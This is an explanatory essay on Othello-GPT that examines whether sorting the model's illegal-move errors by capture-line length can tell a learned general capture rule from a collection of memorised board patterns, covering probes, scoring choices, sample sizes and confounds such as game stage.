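# Error rates by capture-line length as a test of rule use in board-game models

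## Othello's capture rule and the models trained on it

Othello is a board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and capture each other's discs by trapping them in straight lines. Since 2022 it has also been a test case in machine learning. A neural network trained only on lists of moves can learn to continue a game legally, and because the rules are short and exact, researchers can check every prediction it makes. They agree that the network is almost always right but disagree about how it makes its predictions. It may compute something equivalent to the capture rule, which covers a line of one disc and a line of six in the same way, or it may have learned many separate patterns that together cover nearly every case. Sorting the network's errors by line length is one way to look for the difference. There is no obvious reason for a single procedure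 to fail more often on long lines, but a set of patterns could well have gaps where examples are rare.

### The rule

The game opens with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, every move must outflank at least one opposing disc. To outflank, a player places a disc so that an unbroken row of the opponent's discs has one of the player's own at each end, then turns over the whole row. Rows can run horizontally, vertically or diagonally. Most important here, a disc may outflank any number of discs in any number of directions at once, according to KDE's manual for its Othello program, KReversi.

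The board below shows a game after the six moves C4, C3, D3, C5, C6, F4. Black's discs are x, White's are o, and it is Black's turn.

```
    A B C D E F G H
 1  . . . . . . . .
 2  . . * . . . . .
 3  . . o x . . . .
 4  . . o o o o . .
 5  . . o x o . . .
 6  . . x . . . . .
 7  . . . . . . . .
 8  . . . . . . . .
```

Black may play C2, marked with an asterisk. The three discs below it are white and the next, on C6, is black, so the move turns C3, C4 and C5 black. Black may not play B4, although there are four white discs in a row to its right, because G4, at the far end, is empty instead of black. The diagonals from B4 through C3 and C5 also run into empty squares.

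A capture line is a straight run of opposing discs with the square being played at one end and one of the player's own discs at the other. Its line length, k, is the number of opposing discs in it. C2 is legal through one capture line with k = 3, F3 through one with k = 1, and B3 through two with k = 1. On an 8×8 board, k cannot exceed 6 because the two ends take up two of the eight squares. A square s is legal if it is empty and if, for some direction d (out of eight) and some k of at least 1, the squares s + d, s + 2d, …, s + kd all hold opposing discs and s + (k + 1)d holds one of the player's own.

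Under the World Othello Federation's rules, a player also may not skip over a disc of their own colour to capture discs beyond it. Captures do not chain, so discs trapped only because their neighbours turned over stay as they are. A player with no legal move forfeits the turn, but nobody may pass by choice. The game ends when neither side can move, and the player with more discs wins.

### Othello-GPT

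For the main experiment in *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in games made up of random legal moves, with no attempt to win. Othello-GPT is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and internal vectors of 512 numbers. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model but generous for a board game.

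The training set held 20 million games, each recorded only as a list of squares. The vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 lies next to C5, or that there is a board at all. Forfeited turns are not recorded either. Cao and colleagues point out that the same colour then moves twice in a row, so counting moves is not enough to tell whose turn it is.

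When moves are chosen at random, every legal move is equally likely, so the best possible prediction divides probability equally among them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the trained model as doing this. In the position above, Black has five legal moves (B3, B5, C2, F3 and F5), so a perfect model would give each a probability of one fifth.

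Li and colleagues tested the model on partial games from a held-out set and measured its top-1 error rate, the share of positions in which its most probable next move is illegal. The rate was 0.01% for the model trained on random games, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. It was still only 0.02% when they withheld a quarter of the game tree from training, so the model cannot simply have memorised games. A separate check in 2025, on 1,024 games, gave 0.007%. At just under 60 predictions per game, that is about four illegal choices in total, very few from which to estimate how the error rate varies with capture-line length.

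A second version, trained on championship games between human players, had a much higher error rate of 5.17%. Strategic play may contribute to this, but the championship set is also small, with about 140,000 games before Li and colleagues set aside a fifth for validation. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven other language models on the same two collections. Their GPT-2, trained from scratch, had an error rate of 5.6% with the full championship set and 13.6% with 200,000 random games. The two figures come from different test games, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a shortage of data explains much of the championship model's higher error rate.

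In the same experiments, the seven models still picked an illegal move in roughly 8% to 17% of cases after training on 2 million random games. With the full set, the rate fell below 0.1% for every model. The need for so much data is consistent with a model learning patterns one by one. It is also consistent with a model learning rules, since a network that has to learn the board's geometry before it can apply any rule might need just as many games.

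Top-1 error is a lenient measure. A model that gave C2 no probability in the position above, and split it all among the other four legal moves, would still score perfectly there. Cao and colleagues used a harsher test in which the model played 1,000 whole games, drawing each move at random from its own probabilities. Of these games, 885 were legal throughout. The other 11.5% imply an illegal move about once in 500, some twenty times the top-1 rate. They also summed the probability the model placed on illegal moves, excluding positions where a player had to forfeit, and found that it accumulates to 7.1% per game by move 58.

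Some of these errors don't involve capture lines. Cao and colleagues separately count moves onto occupied squares, moves onto empty squares that capture nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. An error rate that combines these classes is weak evidence of whether the model handles long capture lines worse than short ones.

### Two jobs: tracking the board and checking legality

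Getting from a list of moves to a legal next move involves two different pieces of work. *MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for building variants of the game, makes the division explicit by defining a game as a triple (B₀, V, U). B₀ is the starting board. The update rule U takes a move and a board and returns the next board, with the captured discs turned over. The validation rule V takes a board and returns the set of legal moves. After moves m₁ to mₜ, then,

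Bᵢ = U(mᵢ, Bᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, t, and the legal moves are V(Bₜ).

Applying U over and over is board tracking. Applying V to the result is the legality check.

Board tracking is probably the harder of the two. In the example, D4 never appears in the move list, yet it changes color four times in six moves: it starts white, turns black on move 1, white on move 2, black on move 3 and white again on move 6. An ordinary program tracks these changes by replaying the game one move at a time. Othello-GPT cannot replay a full game this way, because it has only eight layers, which run in a fixed sequence. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) notes that a full replay would take 60 layers. Othello-GPT must therefore compress the replay somehow.

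U flips the discs on capture lines, and V looks for those lines. A model could therefore fail on a long line in the current position either because it checks long lines badly or because it misread a disc earlier in the game.

Researchers use probes to test whether the model tracks the board. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as the state of one square, from the model's internal activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix W and converts the three resulting numbers into probabilities, softmax(Wx), one for each possible state of the square.

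Li and colleagues first used linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, only somewhat better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but non-linearly.

Nanda and colleagues found that the labels caused the linear probe's low accuracy. When they labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe read it correctly up to 99.6% of the time, against about 75% with "black", "white" and "empty". A disc that counts as "mine" on one turn counts as "yours" on the next, even if its colour has not changed. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine the label with whose turn it is, which a linear map cannot do. The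 relative labels are also convenient for checking legality. A capture line always reads "yours, …, yours, mine" outward from the empty square, whichever colour is moving, so the same check works for both players.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Both teams therefore also edited the activations and found that the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

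The model does not always finish tracking the board before it works out which moves are legal. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the model's top predictions matched the full set of legal moves. From about move 30 onward, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. They tentatively suggest that a cruder test is often enough late in the game, because few empty squares remain and most of them are legal. Editing the board representation still changed the model's moves at that stage, so the model seems to use any such shortcut alongside that representation, not instead of it.

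### One procedure or many local checks

It is now fairly well established that Othello-GPT has a usable internal representation of the board. How it gets from the board to the legal moves is a separate question, but descriptions of the model often conflate the two. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), for example, uses Othello to show that a system trained on moves can learn "a hidden internal model of the game rules and board state". The probe results support the claim about the board state, but the claim about the rules needs separate evidence, because an accurate board representation is compatible with almost any way of computing the legal moves.

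One way to check that C2 is legal in the earlier example is to step down the column past the white discs and see whether the next square holds a black one. Rule use here means relying on this procedure, which works from any square, in any direction and for any k. A network could instead have a detector for this one pattern, which responds when C2 is empty, C3 to C5 are "yours" and C6 is "mine". It would need other detectors for a line that stops one square earlier, for the same line starting from D2, and so on. The board has only about a thousand such patterns, so a network with 25 million parameters has ample capacity to learn them separately. Some of the detectors might be pattern heuristics, which are cruder and respond to a configuration that usually, but not always, makes the move legal.

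This disagreement is partly about words. A transformer processes all squares in parallel, so even one that implemented the rule perfectly would run many checks at once, and a person inspecting it could easily mistake them for unrelated fragments. Researchers can test whether the checks cover every case in a uniform way or leave gaps. The internal evidence so far is mixed. Singh and colleagues could describe roughly half the neurons in one late layer with compact logical rules, and they suspect that the rest take part in more distributed computation.

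The idea of examining the errors comes from the reverse-engineering project that Singh and colleagues extend. In a 2024 interim report, the project's team said its best guess was that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules each tied to a small part of the board, although it could not rule out a single succinct algorithm working alongside them. The team thought these heuristics might explain why the model makes mistakes. A few lines of code can find the legal moves in Othello without error, but the model, with millions of parameters, still gets one prediction in ten thousand wrong. The team suggested that the errors might fall on rare edge cases that the heuristics handle badly, and that someone should check whether they do.

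They did not specify which cases count as rare. Line length is an attractive way to make the suggestion precise, because the rule is the same for every length and length is easy to count on the board. A capture line of k discs depends on the state of k + 2 squares, so a line of one disc depends on three squares and a line of six depends on all eight squares of a row, column or long diagonal.

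## What a rule and a set of patterns each predict about errors

A correct rule and a complete list of patterns allow the same moves in every position, so no test of errors can tell them apart. Line length is informative only if the two fail in different ways when they are imperfect. That difference is hard to quantify because a rule applied to a slightly misread board can make more errors on long lines, just as a set of patterns can.

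### The same check written two ways

Programs usually check whether a move is legal by scanning outward from the empty square. In a Reversi program hosted by Florida State University, the code loops over eight directions and, in each, steps one square at a time while the squares hold opposing discs. If it stops on one of the player's own discs, the discs it passed over are captured. If no direction yields a capture, the move is illegal. The code uses the same loop whether a line has one disc to capture or six.

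Faster programs check every square at once. Chess Programming Wiki's *Othello* recommends a "fill", which starts from the player's own discs, spreads in one direction through adjoining opposing discs, and then moves one square further. If that square is empty, it is a legal move. In the simplest version, each step extends the fill by one disc, so a program that stopped after three steps would find lines up to k = 3 and miss longer ones. The wiki also names the Kogge-Stone fill, which doubles its reach at each step and covers six discs in three steps. A network with eight layers could likewise have a general procedure but too few steps to finish it on longer lines.

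Since k cannot exceed 6, the whole check also fits in a finite list. Each entry is one pattern, with a starting square s, a direction d and a length k, and it holds when

empty(s) AND yours(s + d) AND … AND yours(s + kd) AND mine(s + (k + 1)d).

A pattern for a line of k opposing discs has k + 2 conditions: one empty square, the k opposing discs and one of the player's own. A move is legal if at least one pattern from its square holds. Logicians call such an OR of ANDs disjunctive normal form, and Singh and colleagues used the same form to describe Othello-GPT's neurons. Their method fits decision trees that test at most four conditions in a row. They note that such trees may not capture a neuron that depends on five conditions at once, which is the number of conditions for a line with k = 3.

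The patterns are easy to count. In a row of eight squares, k + 2 consecutive squares fit in 7 − k positions. There are eight rows and eight columns, and each position works from either end, which gives 32(7 − k) patterns. A diagonal line needs room for k + 1 further squares both across and up or down the board. This leaves (7 − k)² possible starting squares in each of the four diagonal directions. Together,

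N(k) = 32(7 − k) + 4(7 − k)² = 4(7 − k)(15 − k),

and the sum from k = 1 to k = 6 is 1,036. The four centre squares hold discs from the start, so no move ever begins there. Each of them accounts for eight patterns of length 1, eight of length 2 and three of length 3. Leaving them out removes 76 patterns and gives 960, an average of 16 for each playable square.

| Line length k | Conditions | All patterns | Without centre starts | Share of these starting on the board's edge | Noisy-rule error, p = 0.001 |
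|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 336 | 304 | 38% | 0.30% |
| 2 | 4 | 260 | 228 | 44% | 0.40% |
| 3 | 5 | 192 | 180 | 47% | 0.50% |
| 4 | 6 | 132 | 132 | 52% | 0.60% |
| 5 | 7 | 80 | 80 | 65% | 0.70% |
| 6 | 8 | 36 | 36 | 100% | 0.80% |

A line of six discs (k = 6) needs eight squares, the full width of the board. It must therefore run from edge to edge along one of eight rows, eight columns or two long diagonals, in either direction, which gives 36 patterns. A model that handled edge squares badly would have a high error rate at k = 6 even if length made no difference to it. Ordinary games add further confounds.

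### How the error rate changes with length

A model that applies the rule perfectly to a perfectly tracked board makes no errors at any length. If it occasionally fails for reasons unrelated to the line, its error rate is above zero but the same at every length. If it applies the rule with a fill that has too few steps for the longer lines, it makes few errors up to some length and errs almost every time beyond it, in every part of the board.

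Now suppose that the rule is perfect but the board is not. Let the model misread each square with probability p, independently of the others. It reads all k + 2 squares correctly with probability (1 − p)^(k + 2), so its error rate is about

1 − (1 − p)^(k + 2).

With p = 0.001, this gives 0.30% for one disc and 0.80% for six, as in the last column of the table. A rising curve therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks a rule. But for small p the formula is close to (k + 2)p, so going from one disc to six multiplies the error by at most 8/3, or about 2.7. A tenfold rise would need some other cause, such as squares on long lines being harder to read.

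Raju and Netrapalli (2026) make a similar argument about large language models in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on repetitive tasks such as list reversal and arithmetic. Accuracy fell as the tasks grew longer, including when the prompt spelled out the algorithm. They attribute this to small errors in the attention mechanism that add up until they cross a threshold, and offer this explanation as an alternative to the view that the models' reasoning collapses. The simplest formula, in which each of l output tokens has an independent probability r of being wrong and accuracy is (1 − r)^l, fitted their data poorly. Their analysis suggests that errors at different positions are correlated.

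Misread squares in Othello are probably correlated too. A model that overlooks a capture misreads every disc in the captured run. An overlooked forfeit could be worse, because the model may then assign every disc on the board to the wrong player. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the released Othello-GPT predicts a legal move in 99.94% of positions overall but in only 98.67% of those just after a forfeit, so its error rate there is more than twenty times as high. If a model always reads the squares of a line either all correctly or all incorrectly, the error rate is p at every length and the curve is flat again.

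The formula also counts every misread square as a miss, although many misreadings don't change whether the model finds the move legal. In the earlier example, Black can play C2 because C3, C4 and C5 are white and C6 is black. If the model misreads C5 as black, the scan stops one square early but still finds two discs to capture, so the model still treats C2 as legal. The model misses the move only if it misreads C3 as black, which leaves nothing to capture, or C6 as white, which removes the closing disc. Only the first captured disc and the closing disc matter in this way at any length, so if colour mistakes were the only kind, the miss rate would be about 2p, or 0.2% in the example, whether the line held one disc or six.

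Mistaking an occupied square for an empty one, by contrast, breaks the line wherever the square is. Such mistakes are probably rarer than mistakes about colour, because the move list shows directly which squares have discs, while a disc's colour depends on the whole history of captures. So a rule working from a noisy board may well have a nearly flat curve for misses, and the standard formula is better treated as an upper limit.

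For a model that learns its patterns separately, length has no direct effect at all. What counts is how often each pattern occurred in training. Let pattern i occur nᵢ times, and let f(n) be the error rate on a pattern with n examples, which falls as n grows. If the test games resemble the training games, the error at length k is the average of f(nᵢ) over the patterns of that length, weighted by nᵢ. Suppose, purely for illustration, that f(n) = c/n for some constant c. The weights then cancel, leaving

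error(k) = c × N(k) / (total occurrences of patterns of length k).

In other words, the error rate is inversely proportional to how often an average pattern of that length occurs.

If a coin toss decided the colour of every disc, each extra opposing disc would halve a pattern's frequency and double the error rate. A rate of 0.01% at k = 1, for example, would rise 32-fold to 0.32% at k = 6, which is far steeper than the noisy rule allows. The real curve should be less steep, because a capture in Othello turns a whole run to one colour, which should make long runs more common than they would be with coin tosses. The curve may not be smooth either, since a model could do better on a common long pattern than on a rare short one.

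Even rare patterns can also appear many times in a large set of games. Twenty million games contain about 1.2 billion positions, so a pattern that occurs once in 100,000 positions has about 12,000 examples. If that is enough to learn a reliable detector, a pattern learner's error curve will be flat too.

Smaller training sets may be more revealing because they should produce more errors to study. Yuan and Søgaard found that getting the error rate below 0.1% takes a large volume of training data. With a tenth of the data, a pattern learner should treat each pattern roughly as the fully trained model would treat one ten times rarer. If researchers plotted error rate against the number of training examples of each pattern, the two models should fall on about the same curve. A noisy rule gives no reason to expect a shared curve, because a model with less data would misread more squares and make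 more errors on common and rare patterns alike.

### Comparing lines of the same length

Error rates can rise with line length for both a noisy rule and a pattern learner, so comparing lines of the same length is more informative. A rule that works from any square in any direction should be equally accurate on all 180 playable patterns with k = 3, while a pattern learner should make more errors on patterns that were rare in its training data.

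Misread boards also complicate this comparison, because some squares are harder to track than others. A disc near the centre can flip many times, while one in a corner can never flip. The formula for a noisy rule then becomes 1 − ∏(1 − pⱼ), where the product runs over the squares of the line and pⱼ is the chance of misreading square j. Researchers can estimate pⱼ with a probe. After they account for it, a model that uses the rule should show no systematic difference in error rate between places or directions.

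Researchers can also compare a line with its reverse. The line that makes C2 legal would make C6 legal instead if C6 were empty and C2 held the closing disc. The two patterns use the same five squares, but one may have occurred much more often in training than the other.

The symmetries of the opening position allow a closer match. The position looks the same after a half turn or a reflection in either long diagonal, so every random game has three counterparts that are just as likely. The line from C2 down to C6 corresponds to the lines from B3 across to F3, F7 up to F3, and G6 across to C6. Apart from chance variation, all four lines occurred equally often in training, and their squares were equally hard to track. A quarter turn does not work because it swaps the colours of the four starting discs, while Black still moves first.

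Even so, the comparison can only provide evidence against a rule. One procedure for the whole board treats the four copies alike. A pattern learner with equal numbers of examples of each copy would also do about equally well on them on average, so equal error rates fit both accounts. But because it learns each copy separately, it could be good at one and poor at its mirror image. A clear difference between copies is therefore evidence of separate learning, in either the legality check or the board tracking.

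The test games must have the same symmetry. Cao and colleagues found that a public collection of about 990,000 random games is sorted alphabetically and cut off at a size limit. As a result, only 10.78% of the games open with E6, instead of the 25% expected under symmetry. They point out that totals for individual squares can therefore look lopsided even if the model treats the board symmetrically.

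Li and colleagues deliberately skewed one training set by removing one of the four opening moves, which withheld a quarter of the game tree. As a result, mirror-image patterns no longer occurred equally often. A model that learns patterns from this set should do slightly worse on those that would have come from the missing games. The effect may be too small to detect, because most patterns can arise from any opening.

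Language researchers have long tested for frequency effects. Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, compared regular English past tenses such as "walked" with irregular ones such as "swung". People extend both kinds to invented words, but researchers dispute whether they do so by rule, by analogy with stored examples, or by a mixture of the two. Berent, Pinker and Shimron cite evidence that people easily apply regular inflection to rare words and to new words unlike any they know, and take this as a sign that regular inflection does not depend on memorised forms. If a model did equally well on common and rare capture lines, that would likewise suggest that it does not depend on memorised lines.

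The sign is not conclusive. Ellis and Schmidt trained a simple connectionist network, which works only from learned associations, on the same materials as human learners, and its performance closely matched theirs. In *The case for rules in reasoning*, Smith, Langston and Nisbett (1992) proposed eight criteria for deciding whether people use abstract rules. Relying on just one seems unwise for Othello too.

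The most demanding version of the frequency test uses patterns that never occurred in training. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) describes a "partial exposure" test, in which a learner has seen every feature separately but must classify a new combination. A learner that has found the rule uses the one feature that matters, while one that compares the new case with stored examples favors neither answer. In an Othello version, researchers would remove from the training data every game in which C2 becomes legal through this line, but keep games with other lines of three and other ways of playing C2. A model with a general rule should still treat the move as legal. A model with separate patterns would have no detector for this line, although a cruder heuristic might happen to give the right answer.

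### Long runs that capture nothing

False alarms need a separate test, because even a crude heuristic can have no misses. For example, every legal move satisfies the heuristic "allow any empty square next to an opposing disc", so its miss rate is zero at every capture-line length, the same as a perfect rule's. But in the example position with Black to move, it allows 16 squares, of which only five are legal.

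Near-misses, in which a run of opposing discs ends at an empty square or the edge of the board, are the most useful cases for exposing such heuristics. B4 is a near-miss because the four white discs to its right lead to an empty square on G4. G4 is another, with the same run in the opposite direction, and so are B2 and F6, at either end of the white diagonal C3, D4, E5. Of the five empty squares at the end of a run of three or more white discs, only C2 is legal. A near-miss can be longer than any capture line, because seven opposing discs may stretch from the square beside the move to the far edge, with no room for a closing disc.

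How a heuristic handles near-misses depends on what it leaves out. A heuristic that ignores the far end of the line accepts them all. One that counts each opposing disc as further evidence will produce more false alarms and fewer misses as the run gets longer. A detector for the exact pattern requires the closing disc, so a run without one does not activate it, however long the run is.

A perfect rule rejects every near-miss, but misreading the board can again cause errors. If the model mistakes D4, E4 or F4 for black, the white discs between it and B4 appear to be trapped, and B4 looks legal. Mistaking the colour of C4, the first disc in the run, doesn't have this effect. A colour mistake on any of the other k − 1 discs can therefore cause a false alarm, and the combined rate is about (k − 1)p. With p = 0.001, that is zero for a run of one, 0.3% for a run of four and 0.6% for a run of seven.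 Mistaking the empty square at the far end for a black disc would add a little more.

If most misreadings concern colour, a noisy rule's miss rate stays nearly flat as capture lines get longer, while its false-alarm rate rises. Someone who plotted only the false alarms might conclude that long runs make the model's legality check fail, when the check works and the errors come from its board tracking.

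Existing error counts do not separate these cases. Cao and colleagues divide moves that capture nothing into those with no discs nearby, those next to only the player's own discs, and those next to an opposing disc that the move fails to bracket. Most near-misses fall into the unbracketed class, which does not distinguish a single disc from a run of six. Near-misses on squares that are legal for the opponent go into a separate class. A stratified test would have to sort both classes by run length. It would also need a convention for squares like E3, where Black faces three runs of white discs and can capture none of them.

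## Measuring errors by line length in ordinary games

No published study appears to report an Othello model's error rate for each line length, or how often each length occurs in random games. Li and colleagues, Yuan and Søgaard, and Cao and colleagues all give totals that mix short and long lines. Measuring this would take little compute, since Cao and colleagues say that each of their tests of the model took minutes on one GPU, and Othello-GPT and large collections of games are already public. It would be harder to choose a score that exposes failures on long lines, and to separate the effect of length from the effects of other factors that tend to accompany it.

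### From game records to error rates

The test needs games that the model did not see in training. Li and colleagues set aside 3,796,010 random games for validation, and anyone can generate more. A program replays each game from the opening to find the exact board after each move and any forfeited turns. After each move except the last, the model predicts the next one from the moves so far, so a game of 60 moves gives 59 predictions.

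For every position, the program then scans outward from each empty square and writes down all the capture lines it finds. In the earlier example, after C4, C3, D3, C5, C6 and F4, Black's list looks like this:

| Legal move | Capture lines end at | Lengths | Single-line move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | D3 and D5 | 1 and 1 | No |
| B5 | D5 and D3 | 1 and 1 | No |
| C2 | C6 | 3 | Yes, k = 3 |
| F3 | D5 | 1 | Yes, k = 1 |
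| F5 | D5 and D3 | 1 and 1 | No |

Only C2 and F3 go into the count. A model could find B3 through either of two lines, so a correct answer there doesn't show which line it recognised. The miss rate for length k is the fraction of single-line moves of that length that the model misses.

Dropping the other moves may bias the long-line sample toward unusual positions, because long lines occur mostly on crowded boards, where a move often captures in several directions. The dropped moves can still be used to check whether the model misses lines independently. If it missed each line independently 0.3% of the time, it would miss both lines of a two-line move, and so miss the move, only once in about 110,000 cases. A much higher rate would suggest that the misses share a cause, such as confusion about whose turn it is.

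False alarms need a separate denominator, the number of empty squares where the player may not move. The example position has 49 such squares, 11 of which touch a white disc. The program can group these squares by the longest run of opposing discs that starts next to them. B4 then goes in the group for runs of four. E3, which borders two runs of two discs and one run of one, goes in the group for runs of two. A stricter version would keep only squares that border a single run. Squares with no opposing disc beside them form a separate group, which gives a baseline for mistakes unrelated to runs.

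The public collection that Cao and colleagues used has too few games that open with E6, and its alphabetical order puts games with similar openings together. Their program shuffled the games only within a buffer of 10,000, so a request for N games reads only the first N + 10,000 in the file. Changing the random seed replaced about 80% of the games but drew the new ones from the same part of the file, so Cao and colleagues warn that it does not count as a replication. Every game in the collection also lasts exactly 60 moves, which leaves out games that end with squares still empty. Shuffling the whole file would mix the openings it contains, but the missing E6 games and the shorter games would have to come from a different source.

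### Choosing a score

Most published error rates for Othello models are top-1 rates, which are too lenient for this test. A model that never recognised a line of more than two discs could still choose a move with a short line almost every time. Its top-1 error would rise only in positions where every legal move depended on a long line.

The table below compares several scores on three invented predictions for the example position. The first is perfect. The second gives almost no probability to C2, the only legal move with a line of three. The third includes every legal move but also gives 15% to B4, the illegal square beside a run of four.

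| | Perfect | C2 almost left out | B4 wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of C2 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.170 |
| Probability of each other legal move | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.170 |
| Probability of B4 | 0 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Is the top move legal? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Errors among the five most probable moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total probability on illegal moves | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| C2's probability divided by 1/K | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.85 |
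| α score | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Checking the five most probable moves is an example of a top-K score, where K is the number of legal moves. Li and colleagues used this score to evaluate their interventions, comparing the model's top K moves with the legal moves and adding up the false positives and false negatives. The two counts are always equal, because each legal move missing from the top K is replaced by an illegal one. Their average error of 0.12 on naturally occurring boards therefore means 0.06 false positives and 0.06 false negatives per position. A top-K score cannot show that a model is too strict or too lenient overall. It also depends only on how the moves are ranked, so the second prediction passes as long as every illegal square has a lower probability than every legal one.

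The total probability on illegal moves, by contrast, rises with false alarms but stays at zero when the model leaves out a legal move and spreads its probability among the other legal moves.

The α score comes from *MetaOthello* and responds to both kinds of error:

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U).

P is the true distribution over legal moves, Q is the model's prediction, and U gives equal probability to all 64 squares and a pass. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a uniform guess scores 0. The framework's model of ordinary Othello averaged an impressive 0.995, but a model could get the same average by making a mistake like the one with C2 in about one position in 70 and predicting the rest perfectly. The average would not show whether those positions were the ones with long lines.

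*MetaOthello* describes an experiment in which an average hid a rare failure. The model was trained on two variants of Othello that mostly allow the same moves but sometimes conflict. When the researchers disabled the small circuit that distinguishes the variants, the total probability on valid moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability on moves that were valid only in the wrong variant rose more than a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

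The most useful score for testing line length is probably the ratio of each move's probability to 1/K, because each move gets its own score, which researchers can match to a line length. They could count a legal move as a miss if its ratio is below one quarter, and an illegal move as a false alarm if its ratio is above that. In the example, where 1/K is 0.2, the cut-off is a probability of 0.05. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so it would be sensible to report results for several.

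A cut-off of one half would be unreliable when K is small. If there is one legal move and the model gives an illegal move the same probability, the legal move's ratio falls to exactly 0.5, even though the model has identified it.

The comparison with 1/K also assumes that the model learned from random play. A model trained on championship games should give strong moves more probability than weak ones, so a low ratio may only mean that the move is bad. One solution is to train the model to match a uniform distribution over all valid continuations, as *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) does for some of its chess models. This makes the ratio meaningful for games with strategic play, but it also gives the model every legal continuation at each step, which is a different learning problem from predicting one recorded move.

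### How many games it takes

At an error rate of 0.01%, 1,000 games with 59 predictions each yield about six errors. If errors are independent, observing six gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.004% to 0.022% for the overall rate. If the six errors were divided among six line lengths, most lengths would have one error or none.

A group with no observed errors can still have a substantial error rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 300 cases without an error rule out only rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above 0.01% takes about 30,000 such cases.

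Scoring every legal move instead of just the top one provides many more cases. At a common rough estimate of ten legal moves per position, 1,000 games would contain 590,000 legal moves. Nobody seems to have published how these are distributed by line length. Suppose one in 10,000 is a single-line move with k = 6. Then 1,000 games contain 59 such moves, and if a model misses none of them, we can only conclude that its miss rate is below about 5%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 cases with no misses, or about 51,000 games. Li and colleagues' validation set is more than 70 times that size.

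Comparing the error rates at two lengths takes more data than bounding the rate at one. The noisy rule in the previous section gave error rates of 0.30% for one disc and 0.80% for six. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3,400 cases of each length. With rates of 0.01% and 0.027%, which have the same ratio, researchers would need about 100,000 of each.

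These calculations treat the cases as independent, which they aren't. If Black does not play C2, the same line may still be there on Black's next turn, and a model that overlooked it once may do so again. Cao and colleagues allow for this in their error estimates by resampling whole games. They draw a new set of games at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, recalculate the rate, and do this 2,000 times to see how much it varies. They found an illegal move in 11.5% of generated games, with an interval of 9.5% to 13.6%.

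Resampling fails for a length with no errors, because every new sample also has none and the interval shrinks to zero. A cautious alternative is to go back to 3/n and let n be the number of games that contain a line of that length, counting each game once.

### The stage of the game

Cao and colleagues describe move number as the strongest nuisance variable (a factor that affects the results but isn't being studied) in their experiments on Othello-GPT's activations. They therefore took equal numbers of cases from each point in the game, with one experiment using 40 cases at each of 25 move numbers.

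Line length needs the same treatment because long lines require a crowded board. Suppose that a fraction d of the squares hold discs, placed independently. A given pattern of length k needs k + 1 occupied squares and one empty square, which occurs with probability

dᵏ⁺¹(1 − d).

This probability is highest when d = (k + 1)/(k + 2). For k = 1, the peak comes when the board is two-thirds full, after about 39 moves, and for k = 6 when it is seven-eighths full, after 52 moves. Between moves 20 and 50, the probability rises by about a quarter for k = 1 but more than 70-fold for k = 6. These are not estimates for actual games, because real discs spread outward in clusters and their colours also matter, but long lines should still be concentrated near the end.

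If long lines occur mostly late in the game, they will look harder whenever late positions are harder for some other reason. For example, a model might miss 0.02% of lines in the first 40 moves and 0.2% after that, whatever their length. If 40% of one-disc lines and 95% of six-disc lines occur after move 40, the model will miss 0.09% of one-disc lines and 0.19% of six-disc lines, about double the rate, even though length has no effect.

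Whether late positions really are harder for Othello-GPT is less clear than it looks. In the 1,000 games that Cao and colleagues had the model generate, the total for all three classes of illegal move (occupied square, no capture, wrong player) reached 7.1% at move 58. Their main text describes this as the probability of an illegal next move and notes that it increases with move number. Their appendix, however, defines the curve as

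1 − ∏(1 − p(t)),

where p(t) is the probability on illegal moves at move t. This is the chance of having made at least one illegal move so far, and it would climb even if every move were equally difficult. A constant 0.13% per move, for example, accumulates to about 7% over 56 moves. The figure of 7.1% is therefore no evidence that the model gets worse late in the game.

The curve also leaves out games after their first illegal move, so the number of games falls from 1,000 to 891. If the model has more trouble with some games than others, the remaining games will be the easier ones, and late moves will look easier than they are. Measuring errors on held-out games avoids this because those games are legal throughout, and none drops out when the model makes a mistake. The curve also leaves out forfeits, which may explain part of the gap between its 7.1% and the 11.5% of generated games that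 contained an illegal move.

It would help to know p(t) for each move and each class of error, with moves that capture nothing divided further by run length. There are plenty of opportunities to observe each class, since 97.8% of the midgame positions that Cao and colleagues searched for an illustration had at least one candidate square for each of the three.

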